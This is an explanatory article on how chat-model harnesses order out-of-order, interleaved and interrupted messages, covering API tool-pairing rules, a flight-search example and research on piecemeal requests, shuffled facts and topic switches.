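# Out-of-order and interleaved messages in conversations with language models

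## What does a model see when messages do not arrive in turn?

Chat models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini answer by reading a text and continuing it. That text holds everything the user, the model and any outside programs have contributed so far, in a single sequence. Companies train these models mostly on conversations in which the parties take turns. A person asks a question, and the model answers, perhaps after looking something up. But in real use, people also send a second message before the model has answered the first, pursue two tasks in one thread, or change their minds while a search is still running, and search results may arrive late or twice. Software has to arrange all of this in a single sequence before the model reads it. Research on out-of-order and interleaved messages examines what models then get wrong and how much that software contributes to the errors.

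### From conversation to transcript

The harness is the software that collects messages, runs programs on the model's behalf, decides when to show the model something new, and builds the transcript. The transcript is a single ordered text made of all messages so far. The model reads it before each reply and has no other view of the conversation. Anthropic describes its Messages API, which developers' software uses to reach Claude, as stateless, meaning that the harness sends the full history every time. Requests to GPT models are stateless too, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*.

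Every message in the transcript carries a role, a label for who it comes from. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the roles that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses at the start of a conversation, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The first two are for the people who build the product, and "assistant" means the model. The labels are taken on trust by design. Under OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, any message labeled "assistant" is presumed to be the model's own earlier output.

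OpenAI's interfaces give program output its own type or role. Anthropic's interface puts it inside a message with the user role, so that role covers both what a person typed and what a program returned, and only a marker on the content block distinguishes them.

The transcript mostly doesn't record when things happened. A user message in Codex, as Bolin prints it, has a type, a role and some content. The format described in Anthropic's *Messages* has an optional field for when a tool fetched a web page, but none for when a user sent a message. Unless the harness writes the time into the text, position is the only evidence of what happened when. Even position can lose detail, because Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and its interface merges two user messages in a row into one turn, whether the user sent them a second or an hour apart.

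Models use tools in a loop, and Bolin describes the Codex version. The harness adds the user's message to the transcript and sends the full transcript to the model. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run some program. If it writes a call, the harness runs the program, appends the call and its output (the tool result) to the transcript, and sends the longer transcript back. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a call. One user request can set off hundreds of calls, so the user may have plenty of time to interrupt.

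In this plain version of the loop, the model writes its tool call and stops, so it isn't really waiting for the tool. The harness keeps track of the pending call, whose result has not yet come back, and anything the user types in the meantime reaches the model only when the harness sends the next request.

The transcript also tends to grow only at the end. Bolin explains that the provider can reuse earlier computation when the old text is an exact prefix of the new text, so when the working directory changes, Codex appends a new message instead of editing the earlier one. A user's correction is also appended, so the original request stays in place and the model has to work out that the later message overrides it.

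### The pairing rule

A model can make several tool calls at once, so each call needs a tag. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the tag is a "call_id", which the tool output refers to. Anthropic's calls have an identifier that works the same way. A tag is enough to match results to calls in any order, but some interfaces also require the results to be in a particular position.

Anthropic has the strictest rule on this point. Its *Handle tool calls* requires a tool result to follow the call it answers with no message in between, and to come before any text in its own message. If a harness breaks the rule, the server rejects the request with a 400 error, the standard web code for a malformed request, and the model reads none of it. The error message usually states that calls "were found without tool_result blocks immediately after". Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists this error and its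 causes.

An invalid transcript can look sensible to a person. Anthropic's interface rejects a transcript in which a user's remark comes between a search call and its result, even if the events happened in that order. It also rejects a message that opens with "Here are the results:" and then gives the results, which Anthropic still listed as an error in November 2026.

OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface has a similar check. In *How to create an assistant message after a function call*, a post on the company's forum, a developer tried to skip a round trip by following a call with a fixed sentence instead of a result. The server returned an error saying that tool messages had to respond to each call. *INVALID TOOL RESULTS*, a help page for the programming library LangChain, produces the same error by answering only one of the model's calls. In *Need Help*, another developer reported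 the error from OpenAI's newer Responses API, which reads "No tool output found for function call".

When Gemini makes several function calls at once, Google checks the order of the calls and results. If Gemini requests the weather in Paris and London together, both calls must come before both results. Alternating calls and results causes a 400 error, according to Google's *Thought signatures*. In the example there, each result contains a temperature and the same function name, but no tag linking it to its call. Only the order of the results connects 15 degrees to Paris, so a harness that swapped them would give each city the other's temperature.

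These checks catch a missing or misplaced piece. They cannot catch a transcript that has the right shape and tells the wrong story.

### One flight search, three transcripts

Suppose a user asks for a flight from Boston to Denver on Monday, and the model calls a search tool. While the search runs, the user writes "make it Tuesday". The Monday results then arrive as a list of departure times and prices with no date. A harness could build at least three transcripts from these events.

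| Place | Arrival order | Result first | Call saved late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's request for a Monday flight | User's request for a Monday flight | User's request for a Monday flight |
| 2 | Model's call, a search for Monday | Model's call, a search for Monday | User's "make it Tuesday" |
| 3 | User's "make it Tuesday" | Tool result, the Monday flights | Model's call, a search for Monday |
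| 4 | Tool result, the Monday flights | User's "make it Tuesday" | Tool result, the Monday flights |

Of the three transcripts, only the arrival-order one keeps the true sequence, and Anthropic's interface rejects it. A developer who runs a downloadable model on their own machines can leave out the check and send it anyway. The model then reads "make it Tuesday" followed directly by a list of Monday's flights, which it could easily mistake for Tuesday's. To avoid this, it has to follow the tag on the result back past the user's message to the call, which specified Monday.

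If the result comes first, the transcript is valid and suggests the right next step, a new search for Tuesday. But it wrongly implies that the user read the Monday list before replying, so "it" might refer to a particular flight on that list (the 8:10, but a day later), or the user might seem to have rejected all of the flights.

Anthropic's answer, for most of its recent models, is to put the timing into words. In Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, the harness places a system message after the tool result: "The user sent the following message while you were working", and then the user's text. Anthropic's stated aim is for Claude to fold the new input into the work under way and not treat it as a fresh request to switch to. (Whether the harness should hold such a message back or insert it straight away, queueing or steering, is a separate choice.)

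Two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, need the other arrangement. They are trained to resist instructions hidden in tool results, and they can mistake a system message in that spot for untrusted text and ignore it. Anthropic recommends for these models that the user's own words go after the result, in the same user message. This produces the result-first transcript in the table, which doesn't show when the user wrote.

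The third transcript comes from a harness that saves each user message immediately but saves a tool call only once it has the result. This is a natural way to satisfy the pairing rule, since the call and result are always adjacent, and no error appears. But the transcript shows a user who asked for Monday, corrected it to Tuesday, and got a search for Monday from a model that had apparently read both messages. On Anthropic's interface, the request and the correction merge into a single turn. The Monday search therefore looks like the model's own mistake, and the model could apologise and search again. It could also assume its earlier call was correct and present the Monday flights as Tuesday's, which is worse because the user has no way to tell until they get to the airport.

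### Four kinds of disturbance

The flight example contains several problems at once, and they need separate names because they can occur separately.

A message is out of order when its place in the transcript does not match the order of the events or requests it concerns. The late-saved call is the clearest case, because the search happened before the correction but appears after it in the transcript. In the arrival-order transcript, the Monday list is in the right place by time but out of order with respect to requests, because it follows a request it does not answer.

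Interleaving, the mixing of messages from two or more topics, tasks or speakers in one transcript, can cause trouble even when every message is in the right order. If the user has also asked about a hotel in Denver, "Make it Tuesday" could move the flight, the check-in or both. The message could also come from a travelling companion who shares the thread. The user role does not distinguish between two people unless the harness adds their names to the text, so their merged messages would read as one person changing their mind.

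An interruption is a user message that arrives before the model has finished the work already asked for. The difficulty is what to do with the unfinished part. "Make it Tuesday", sent during a search for Monday, replaces that search. In an example from Anthropic, the user writes "also update the changelog before you finish" during a test run, which adds a task and cancels nothing. The code of Docs.rs' *agent-sdk 0.9.2*, a toolkit for building agents in the programming language Rust, includes a third case. The user cancels a long-running command and then writes "never mind, what's the time?", which drops the old task. All three messages can appear in the same position under the same role, so the wording has to distinguish them.

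Tool results can also come late, go stale or repeat. A stale result was right when the tool produced it, but later events have overtaken it. The Monday list goes stale the moment the user types "Tuesday", though every price on it may still be correct. Cancelling the search leaves its call in the transcript, and the pairing rule still requires a result. The Rust toolkit supplies one that reads "Cancelled by user". If another harness did this and the real Monday flights arrived afterwards, it would have no open call to attach them to, so it would have to discard them or enter them under a role that doesn't quite fit. A harness that retries a search after a timeout may also end up with two Monday lists at different prices. Their tags show which call each list answers, but not which prices still hold.

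### Harness fault and model fault

When a user asks for Tuesday and gets Monday, they can't tell from the screen whether the harness or the model failed. A harness fault is an error in building the transcript, where a message is missing, misplaced, mislabelled or stripped of something the model needed. A model fault is a misreading of a correct transcript. One way to tell them apart is to give only the transcript to a careful person who knows the format. If that person would make the same mistake, the harness is at fault.

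The transcript with the late-saved call fails this test, since nobody could learn from it that the search came first. The result-first transcript passes, because anyone would see that a Tuesday search is due, and a model that offers the Monday flights has misread it. Responsibility is less clear-cut when an interface allows arrival order. A careful reader would follow the tag and get it right, so the error is the model's, but the harness made that error more likely by using an order it could easily have avoided.

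Providers' troubleshooting advice shows that a fault in the harness can easily look like a fault in the model. If GPT-5.5 appears to treat a progress update as its final answer, OpenAI tells developers to check whether their software has kept a field called "phase" on the assistant's messages. If Claude runs tools one after another when it could run them together, the first cause Anthropic suggests is that the harness returned each earlier result in a separate message. If Claude resists an instruction or asks the user to confirm it, the harness may have put the instruction inside a tool result, where Claude is trained to distrust it. For example, a harness could cause this by putting "make it Tuesday" in the flight results.

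Developers run into the same confusion. In a Google forum thread titled *Model cannot focus on most recent user request when function calling*, a summary lists format rules, although the title sounds like a complaint about attention. According to the summary, the function result must come immediately after its call, match it in number and function name, and have the role "function", not "user".

The two faults are sometimes hard to separate, because whether a transcript is correct depends on what the model has learned to handle. For example, Anthropic says that Sonnet 5.5 may ignore the kind of system message used to tell Claude Opus 5.5 about a user's new request. A careful person would understand that message, so by the test above the fault is Sonnet's. But Anthropic has documented the problem and published a format that avoids it, so a developer who keeps using the old format is partly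 responsible.

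## Do answers get worse when the same information comes in a different order?

The three flight transcripts contain the same four messages in different orders. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, they tested what happens when a user gives a request in pieces instead of all at once, which is slightly different from changing the order of the same messages.

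### A request in pieces

The researchers took 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks and split each into small pieces called shards. In one request, a school arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. The first shard always gives the general aim, here how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and each of the others adds one detail. A model given only the rate and the target will probably answer three hours. With the melting included, the correct answer is five hours, because 8 of the 20 snowballs made each hour melt.

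In four of the six tasks, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece of information per turn and reworded it to fit the conversation. The model under test could reply in any form. If a reply contained a full answer, the software scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out, so an early wrong guess carried no penalty in itself.

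The researchers compared this with two single-message conditions, one containing the original request and the other containing all the pieces as a bulleted list. They used the list to check whether cutting up and rewording the request had lost any information. The tasks were writing code, writing database queries, calling functions, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They tested fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

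Scores were an average of 39% lower when the request came in pieces than when it came all at once. Sending the same pieces together as a bulleted list kept 95% of the original score, so the rewording explains very little of the drop. The models mostly became less consistent. Each model attempted each request ten times, and its 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, while the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

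These results show how much worse answers get when a request arrives in pieces. The order of the pieces could have made answers worse still only if it was awkward, and accounts differ on whether it was. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, write that the original experiment shuffled the pieces at random, which could mean changing a variable before it has been defined. But Laban and colleagues describe telling the simulated user to choose whichever piece fitted most naturally into the conversation so far.

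Their paper does use random shuffling as a quality check. They shuffled every piece except the first, put all the pieces in a single message, and threw out any request whose score fell below 80% of the original. The benchmark is therefore poorly suited to measuring order effects, because the check removed the requests most sensitive to order before the experiment began.

### Restoring a natural order

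Liu and colleagues put the pieces of each request in a fixed logical order, with the problem first and the constraints after it, and ran four of the six tasks on three models. The losses were still large. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% on complete requests and 48.5% on requests in pieces. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

They didn't run a shuffled version alongside this one. Their result shows that piecemeal requests cause trouble even in a sensible order, but it can't isolate the cost of disorder. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is GPT-4o-mini, which took both tests and scored about 87% on complete requests each time. These are its scores, in percent, when the same kinds of request came in pieces:

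| Task | Simulated user chose the next piece (2025) | Fixed natural order (2026) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50.3 | 51.4 | +1.1 |
| Database queries | 40.2 | 52.5 | +12.3 |
| Function calls | 52.4 | 45.5 | −6.9 |
| Arithmetic | 58.7 | 64.9 | +6.2 |
| Average | 50.4 | 53.6 | +3.2 |

Natural order appears to recover about 3 points of a 36-point loss, but that difference could easily be noise. Function calls got worse in the more sensible order, which is hard to explain, and the two experiments differ in other ways, such as the number of runs. Results on this benchmark can also differ between experiments by much more than 3 points. On all six tasks, GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the 2025 experiment but about 19 in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

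### The clarification first or last

A better test changes the order within a single experiment. Lin, Li and colleagues at Meta did this in *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), using 290 short tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each task pairs an ambiguous request with a clarification that settles it. In the paper's opening illustration, a user wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why something failed. The assistant adds some root causes, but the memo still reads as if written for the board.

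The experiment compared three versions of each task: the full request, the clarification first, and the ambiguous request first. The final information was equivalent in all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 54.2% of tasks with the full request, 50.0% with the clarification first, and 42.8% with the ambiguous request first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 62.3%, 55.4%, and 45.7%.

Order alone therefore lowered Pro's score by about 7 points and Flash's by about 10, around 60% of each model's total drop from the full request to the worst version. Pro met the explicit constraints almost as often as before, and Flash's rate fell by only about 4 points, so the scores fell mostly because the answer as a whole did less of what the user had asked for.

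Lin and colleagues think the models settle on one reading too early and then treat the clarification as an addition to it. Their results fit this idea. When the ambiguous request came first, the models succeeded on 69.3% of writing tasks but only 24.4% of coding tasks, and their code contained about twice as many traces of the abandoned reading. The tone of a memo is easy to change, but a wrong assumption about what a function should accept can spread through the whole program. A model may acknowledge the correction and still leave the old function signature in place.

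These findings call for some caution. The explanation predicts that traces of the old reading would increase in both models when the ambiguous request came first, but they didn't do so consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own. The researchers also accept that they haven't ruled out other kinds of sensitivity to order, such as a bias toward recent text. That bias seems unlikely to be the cause, though, because the clarification is the more recent message in the version where the models did worst.

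A bigger difficulty is that order affects what the model itself writes. If the ambiguous request comes first, the model may reply to it before the clarification arrives, and its reply then stays in the transcript. The 7 to 10 points could come from the order of the user's messages, from the model's premature reply, or from both. (Telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions helped in a small test, which belongs with the other prompting remedies.)

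### Blanking out the model's earlier replies

Li and colleagues tested the effect of those replies directly. They ran conversations to the end with the request split into pieces. Then they replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and left the user's messages unchanged. The same model wrote the final reply again, and they scored it on the benchmark.

The models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Luna and Grok 4.5 are newer than the models in the other experiments here, although none of these experiments includes the strongest models of December 2026. When requests came in pieces instead of all at once, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by an average of 0.19, with the smallest drop for Luna (0.14) and the largest for Qwen (0.22). Blanking out the earlier replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 across 2,973 paired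 outcomes. That gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is about a seventh of the average drop.

The small average hides large effects in opposite directions:

- Function calls improved by 0.22, but code got worse by 0.13, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is worth keeping.
- Four of the models did better without their old replies, while DeepSeek V3.2 did worse by 0.15.
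- In the tasks with a plain right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations came out right, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones went wrong.

The blanking probably didn't cause all of those reversals. When the researchers repeated 60 of their other edits, chosen for their large effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the reply it replaced. The improvement was almost identical (0.068, against 0.069 with the single word), so shortening the transcript doesn't explain the gain.

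They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the score, though each conversation had several chances to improve, which inflates this figure. On average, 58% of the replies in a conversation made no difference. A reply's distance from the final request had almost no relation to its effect.

The method may understate the harm that earlier replies do, because the user's messages in these conversations were written in response to those replies. If the model asked whether a function should accept negative numbers and the user said yes, blanking out the question leaves a "yes" with nothing to refer to. Li and colleagues point out that a real user would have written something else.

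### How much of the loss is order?

When a request arrives in pieces, the model's own replies account for about a seventh of the loss on average, and the effect of the pieces' order is too small to detect by comparing separate experiments, which leaves most of the loss unexplained. Simple forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause, because when Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that looked up earlier facts, its score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. The same pieces cause little trouble in a single message, so spreading them over several turns must itself cause some of the loss. One possible reason is that models rely too heavily on the first and last turns and too little on the middle ones, a pattern that Laban and colleagues found in their conversations.

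Order matters much more for ambiguous requests, but no one yet knows how much of its effect comes from the model's early reply. Lin and colleagues changed the order of the user's messages and Li and colleagues blanked out the model's replies, but an experiment would need to do both to separate the two effects.

### Shuffled facts in one message

Another way to exclude the model's replies is to put everything in one message. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave models several short problems together and asked about only one. They changed only the order of the lines.

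One of their tasks uses chains of made-up names. Here is a smaller version with two chains of three steps each. The question is which substance eventually turns into Vesh.

| Line | In order | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talo becomes Brin | Luri becomes Pano |
| 2 | Brin becomes Sefu | Sefu becomes Odra |
| 3 | Sefu becomes Odra | Pano becomes Vesh |
| 4 | Mekk becomes Luri | Talo becomes Brin |
| 5 | Luri becomes Pano | Mekk becomes Luri |
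| 6 | Pano becomes Vesh | Brin becomes Sefu |

The answer is Mekk in both columns. In the ordered version, a reader can start at line 4 and follow the chain down to Vesh, with each line continuing from the one before. In the mixed version, the reader has to find Vesh in line 3, go back to line 1 to see where Pano came from, then skip to line 5 to find Mekk. The lines in between belong to the other chain.

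The researchers used two kinds of shuffling. One rearranged the lines within each problem but kept the problems apart, and the other mixed lines from all the problems together. Arithmetic and chain prompts contained ten problems each, and prompts with analogies contained five. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five open models (Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B):

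| Task | In order | Shuffled within each problem | Mixed across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.5 | 76.3 | 55.1 |
| Chains | 97.9 | 95.4 | 83.7 |
| Analogies | 49.7 | 29.0 | 18.5 |

These order effects are much larger than any in the piecemeal conversations, even though the original order is easy to recover in the example prompts. Every line keeps a label, such as 2.3 for the third line of the second problem, so a model could in principle sort the lines before answering.

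Shuffling the lines within each arithmetic problem lowered the models' scores by 13 points on average, even though the order sometimes makes no difference to the answer. In one sample problem, Julia has 276 tarts, gives away 44, gets 19 back and loses 10, which leaves 241 whatever order the lines come in. The models seem to rely on the usual order of such problems, in which a starting amount is followed by changes.

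Larger models did better with the chains. When lines from all the chains were mixed, Qwen3-14B fell only from 98% to 95%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 96.5% to 69%. But size didn't help in the same way with arithmetic, where Qwen3-14B fell from 98% to 65%. All five models are small by the standards of late 2026. Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on contracts and scientific papers with irrelevant text added, but they didn't shuffle anything because it would have been hard to avoid making the questions themselves more difficult.

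The results probably differ from those of the piecemeal benchmark because the facts are of a different kind. Laban and colleagues wrote pieces that could each stand alone, and removed requests that suffered badly from shuffling. In a chain, each line is useful only together with its neighbours. Corrections in a real conversation are more like these lines. "Make it Tuesday" means nothing without the request it changes, and means something quite different if it follows the wrong one.

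### Why the order of reading could matter

Part of the reason may be how these models process text. They divide it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and build an internal representation of each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, a token can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. In the mixed chain, the model therefore represents "Luri becomes Pano" in line 1 without any information about Mekk. That representation can't change when Mekk appears in line 5, so only later tokens, such as those in the question or the answer, can combine the two facts. In the ordered version, the link from Mekk to Luri is already available when the model processes the line about Pano.

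A user's correction has the same limitation. "Tuesday" can't alter how the model represented "Monday" in the earlier request.

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposes a further problem, which can arise even when the helpful clue comes first. In one example, someone goes fishing and walks to the bank. Gemini correctly said there would be water there. In the next turn, the user asked whether the person could use an ATM at this bank, and Gemini said yes, since most banks have one.

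They explain this with an idea from computing, the race condition, in which two processes run in parallel and the result is right only if one finishes before the other. Here, one process uses the mention of fishing to work out that "bank" means a riverbank, while the other gathers information from "bank" to answer the question. Both run through the same layers. If the model uses "bank" to process the question's tokens at a layer before its meaning is settled, the answer can be wrong, even if the correct meaning emerges a few layers later.

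The researchers tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from 2024. Each prompt contained a clue, an ambiguous word and a yes-or-no question, with up to five irrelevant sentences around the clue. The irrelevant sentences sharply reduced accuracy. To see when the clue mattered, they stopped the model from attending to it at different layers. Blocking it reduced accuracy only in roughly the first half of the layers. From about the halfway point, they could also predict from the model's internal state whether it would answer correctly.

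The most direct evidence comes from moving information between layers. The researchers took the representation of "bank" from a late layer, where its meaning was usually clearer, and put it into an earlier layer of the same model. The model then gave more correct answers. This still worked when they held the representation fixed through the layers in between, which suggests that having the meaning early helped and that extra processing wasn't needed. Random changes to the representation helped far less.

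The gain of more than 30 percentage points on ambiguous words is larger than any single pair of layers produced, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question pair as solved if any of them worked. They found similar patterns in Llama-2-13b-chat.

In all of these prompts, the clue came before the ambiguous word. The experiment didn't test the harder case, where the clue comes afterwards, as most corrections in conversation do. The word's representation then can't include the clue at any layer, so moving that representation from a later layer back to an earlier one wouldn't supply the missing information.

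The model can get around this by writing, for example, a note that the user now wants Tuesday. The note comes after both the request and the correction, so the model can use it in everything it writes afterward. A recap from the user might help for the same reason. But written reasoning doesn't always help. In the piecemeal conversations, the performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped about as much as that of models that don't reason at length. Laban and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models' longer replies left more room for wrong assumptions.

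Later experiments support the race account only indirectly. The shuffled chains show that order matters when facts depend on each other, which fits the one-way reading of text, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether the errors came from a race between layers. Li and colleagues examined the internal states of Qwen3-14B after replacing one of its earlier replies. Replacements that improved the final answer tended to change the model's state at later user messages more than replacements that made no difference. However, how strongly the model attended to a reply didn't indicate whether the reply mattered, and no internal sign they measured was consistent across tasks. A single mechanism found in prompts of 100 to 200 tokens may therefore explain only some of the errors in a long conversation.

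## Why do assistants sometimes answer the wrong message or mix up who spoke?

When a user finishes one topic and starts another, the old messages stay in the transcript, and the model has to recognise that they no longer matter. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models do this.

### Noticing a change of topic

The Netflix researchers built conversations with a topic change at a known point by following the opening of one conversation with the opening of another. One set came from question-and-answer sessions about Wikipedia topics, and the other from casual chats between people playing characters. At each user message, the model had to decide whether the user was changing the topic or continuing it, and list the relevant earlier messages. The correct list is empty when the topic changes.

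Here are the results for six of the models. The detection score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses real switches or reports false ones. "Old kept" is the percentage of switches at which the model listed at least one earlier message as relevant.

| Model | Q&A: detection | Q&A: old kept | Chat: detection | Chat: old kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.76 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 10.9% |
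| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.4% | 0.71 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.62 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 44.6% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88.2% | 0.55 | 94.5% |

GPT-4o-mini detected topic switches in the chats better than any other model, yet at every switch it listed an old message as relevant. Noticing a new topic and dropping the old one therefore seem to be separate abilities. However, the measure is strict because a single stray message counts as a failure, and in small talk a reasonable reader might also consider an earlier remark about someone's dog relevant.

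An opening phrase such as "switching gears" raised o3's detection score in the chats from 0.76 to 0.86 and cut the share of switches where o3 kept old messages from 30.9% to 17.6%. Llama's detection score rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but it still kept old messages at 92.7% of switches.

Sinha and colleagues also moved the switch to different places, from the second user message to the twentieth. Most models did worse when the switch came later, and the models that don't reason at length declined fastest. Part of this decline may come from the scoring, because each conversation has only one switch and a later one gives the model more ordinary messages to flag by mistake. But GPT-4o also missed more of the late switches, which false alarms can't explain.

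All ten models are old by the standards of December 2026. The researchers also didn't score the models' answers, so their results don't measure how often an old message that the model treats as relevant spoils a reply.

### When an old fact replaces the right one

Song, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, scored answers from two small speech models, MOSS-Audio-8B and MiMo-Audio-7B. Each model received several recordings and a written question about one of them. In one case, one recording described a woman's backpack as orange and another described her suitcase as purple. MOSS gave the suitcase's colour correctly when it had only the relevant recording, but chose orange when it had both.

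The main test had 3,000 questions about natural speech. MOSS answered 84.23% correctly when the irrelevant recordings contained none of the possible answers, and 78.73% when they supported wrong answers. MiMo's accuracy fell from 48.23% to 39.67%. The number of recordings stayed the same and the replacements matched the originals in length, so a longer history can't explain the drops.

The models could still represent which event the question was about. When Song and colleagues isolated the part of the internal state that carried this information and copied it from one example into another with a different answer, the models' preferences shifted toward the event in the first example's question. But this information didn't stop the other event's answer from affecting the calculation. For errors that arose naturally, strengthening the signal for the right event and weakening the wrong answer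 each helped, and doing both helped most.

They also blocked attention to the irrelevant recording in the second half of the models' layers. When MOSS answered in its own words, this cut the number of such errors from 151 to 2. With multiple choice, 124 of 175 errors remained, because the wrong answer had already affected how the model represented the question and the options. In these controlled tests, each recording received the same fixed acknowledgement, which rules out the model's own earlier replies as a cause.

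This kind of interference can arise even without language. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind chat models, to predict numbers from examples. Each training sequence followed one rule, either linear or quadratic. The researchers then showed the models up to 20 linear examples followed by up to 20 quadratic ones, and asked them to predict another quadratic value.

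When no linear examples came first, the error was almost zero once the models had seen more than two quadratic examples. Putting linear examples first raised the error, and further quadratic examples reduced it again, though each helped less than the one before. The same broad pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first.

Training order also mattered. Models trained on linear rules and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the final task was quadratic, but they became worse at linear tasks. Models trained on both in random order recovered least. None of the models had trained on a sequence that changed rules partway through, so they had never needed to ignore the early examples. Rød and colleagues make no quantitative claim about large commercial models.

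### Working out who is replying to whom

In group conversations, a model also has to work out which earlier remark each new one answers. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis*, Ravi, David and colleagues (2025) gave this task to seven OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The 12 transcripts came from high-school students in a data science workshop and adults doing a survival exercise, and each group included an AI agent. For each remark, the model had to identify the earlier line that the remark continued or mark the remark as the start of a new thread.

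The researchers measured agreement with human coders using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human coders reached 0.89 among themselves. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 when it labelled a whole transcript at once. It scored 0.67 when it labelled one remark at a time and saw only ten lines, with the links for the previous nine already filled in. The second setup both shortened the text and supplied earlier links, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

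GPT-4.1 linked answers to questions well (0.90) but did badly on changes of topic (0.26) and on remarks where speakers resumed their own point after a pause or interruption (0.43). Suppose one student says "we should plot rainfall", another says "yeah", and the first adds "because it changes every month". The third remark continues the first, but a model may attach it to the "yeah". The scores for each kind of remark come from only three transcripts, and a single coder assigned the categories.

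The coders also found that late replies from the AI agent in the students' groups blurred the boundaries between threads. When the agent lagged, its answer could concern an idea from several turns earlier.

In a different task, Ravi and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to find the remarks that invited a response from someone else. Adding thread labels to a whole transcript raised its kappa from 0.05 to 0.63. When the model saw only ten lines, the labels raised it from 0.60 to 0.64. Showing the model less text therefore helped nearly as much as adding thread labels to the whole transcript.

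### Answers to an older prompt

Users of coding agents have reported that the model sometimes replies to a request it has already dealt with. An undated post by Schmalbach, *OpenAI models answer an older prompt instead of the current one*, describes this happening in long sessions. After the user finishes topic A and moves on to B, the model may handle B properly at first, then suddenly return to A.

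Most of the similar reports that Schmalbach found involve Codex. They cover several GPT-5 models, and no single version of the Codex program accounts for them, so Schmalbach suspects the models but accepts that nobody has publicly established the cause. But a harness fault that survived several updates would produce the same pattern. One model making this mistake in several unrelated harnesses would be better evidence that the models are at fault.

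In *GPT 5.5 acted upon stale information/wrong message instead of latest message*, KamilTheDev gives a more detailed account from a late April 2026 build of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. GPT-5.5 had started fixing a file problem by hand, so the user stopped it and told it to use a particular tool. The model did so and reported success. When the user then asked how to reword a file of instructions, the model replied that the original problem was still there and that it was about to fix it.

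GPT-5.5 may be at fault, since the report of success should have been enough to show that the job was finished. But KamilTheDev had also noticed that, after they stopped a reply and edited the message that prompted it, the model responded as if it had received both versions. If Cursor leaves withdrawn messages in the transcript, even a model that reads carefully could follow the wrong one. A Cursor staff member replied that the company knew of a bug that made the agent respond to a previous conversation, and added that they had just run into it themselves.

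In a later thread, *Agent do not what was asked Codex 5.3*, a user had received a message confirming a change from the previous request. Cursor's staff explained that the agent was running the correct tool calls for the new request, but its final text came from an earlier turn. They said the bug was intermittent, more common in long conversations and not tied to a specific model.

The tool calls were correct, so the newest message had probably reached the model. After that, either the model repeated its old reply or Cursor displayed the wrong text. Cursor's software is more likely to be at fault because several models are affected, but the staff didn't give a cause.

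In one case, a developer traced the cause to a harness. In February, timvisher-dd (2026) was working on software that connects a coding agent to the program in which the user types. When a background command finished, the agent ran an extra turn to deal with its output. The connecting software had already stopped listening, so that turn stayed in a queue. When the user then wrote "yes", the software picked up the leftover turn first, so the user got a response to the finished command.

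Other harness faults could have a similar effect. In the Cursor thread *Chat responds to previous questions (cumulative prompt)*, a user complains that every reply answers all the earlier questions again. A harness that dropped the model's old answers from the transcript would cause this, because the old questions would look unanswered, but it is only a guess that this happened here.

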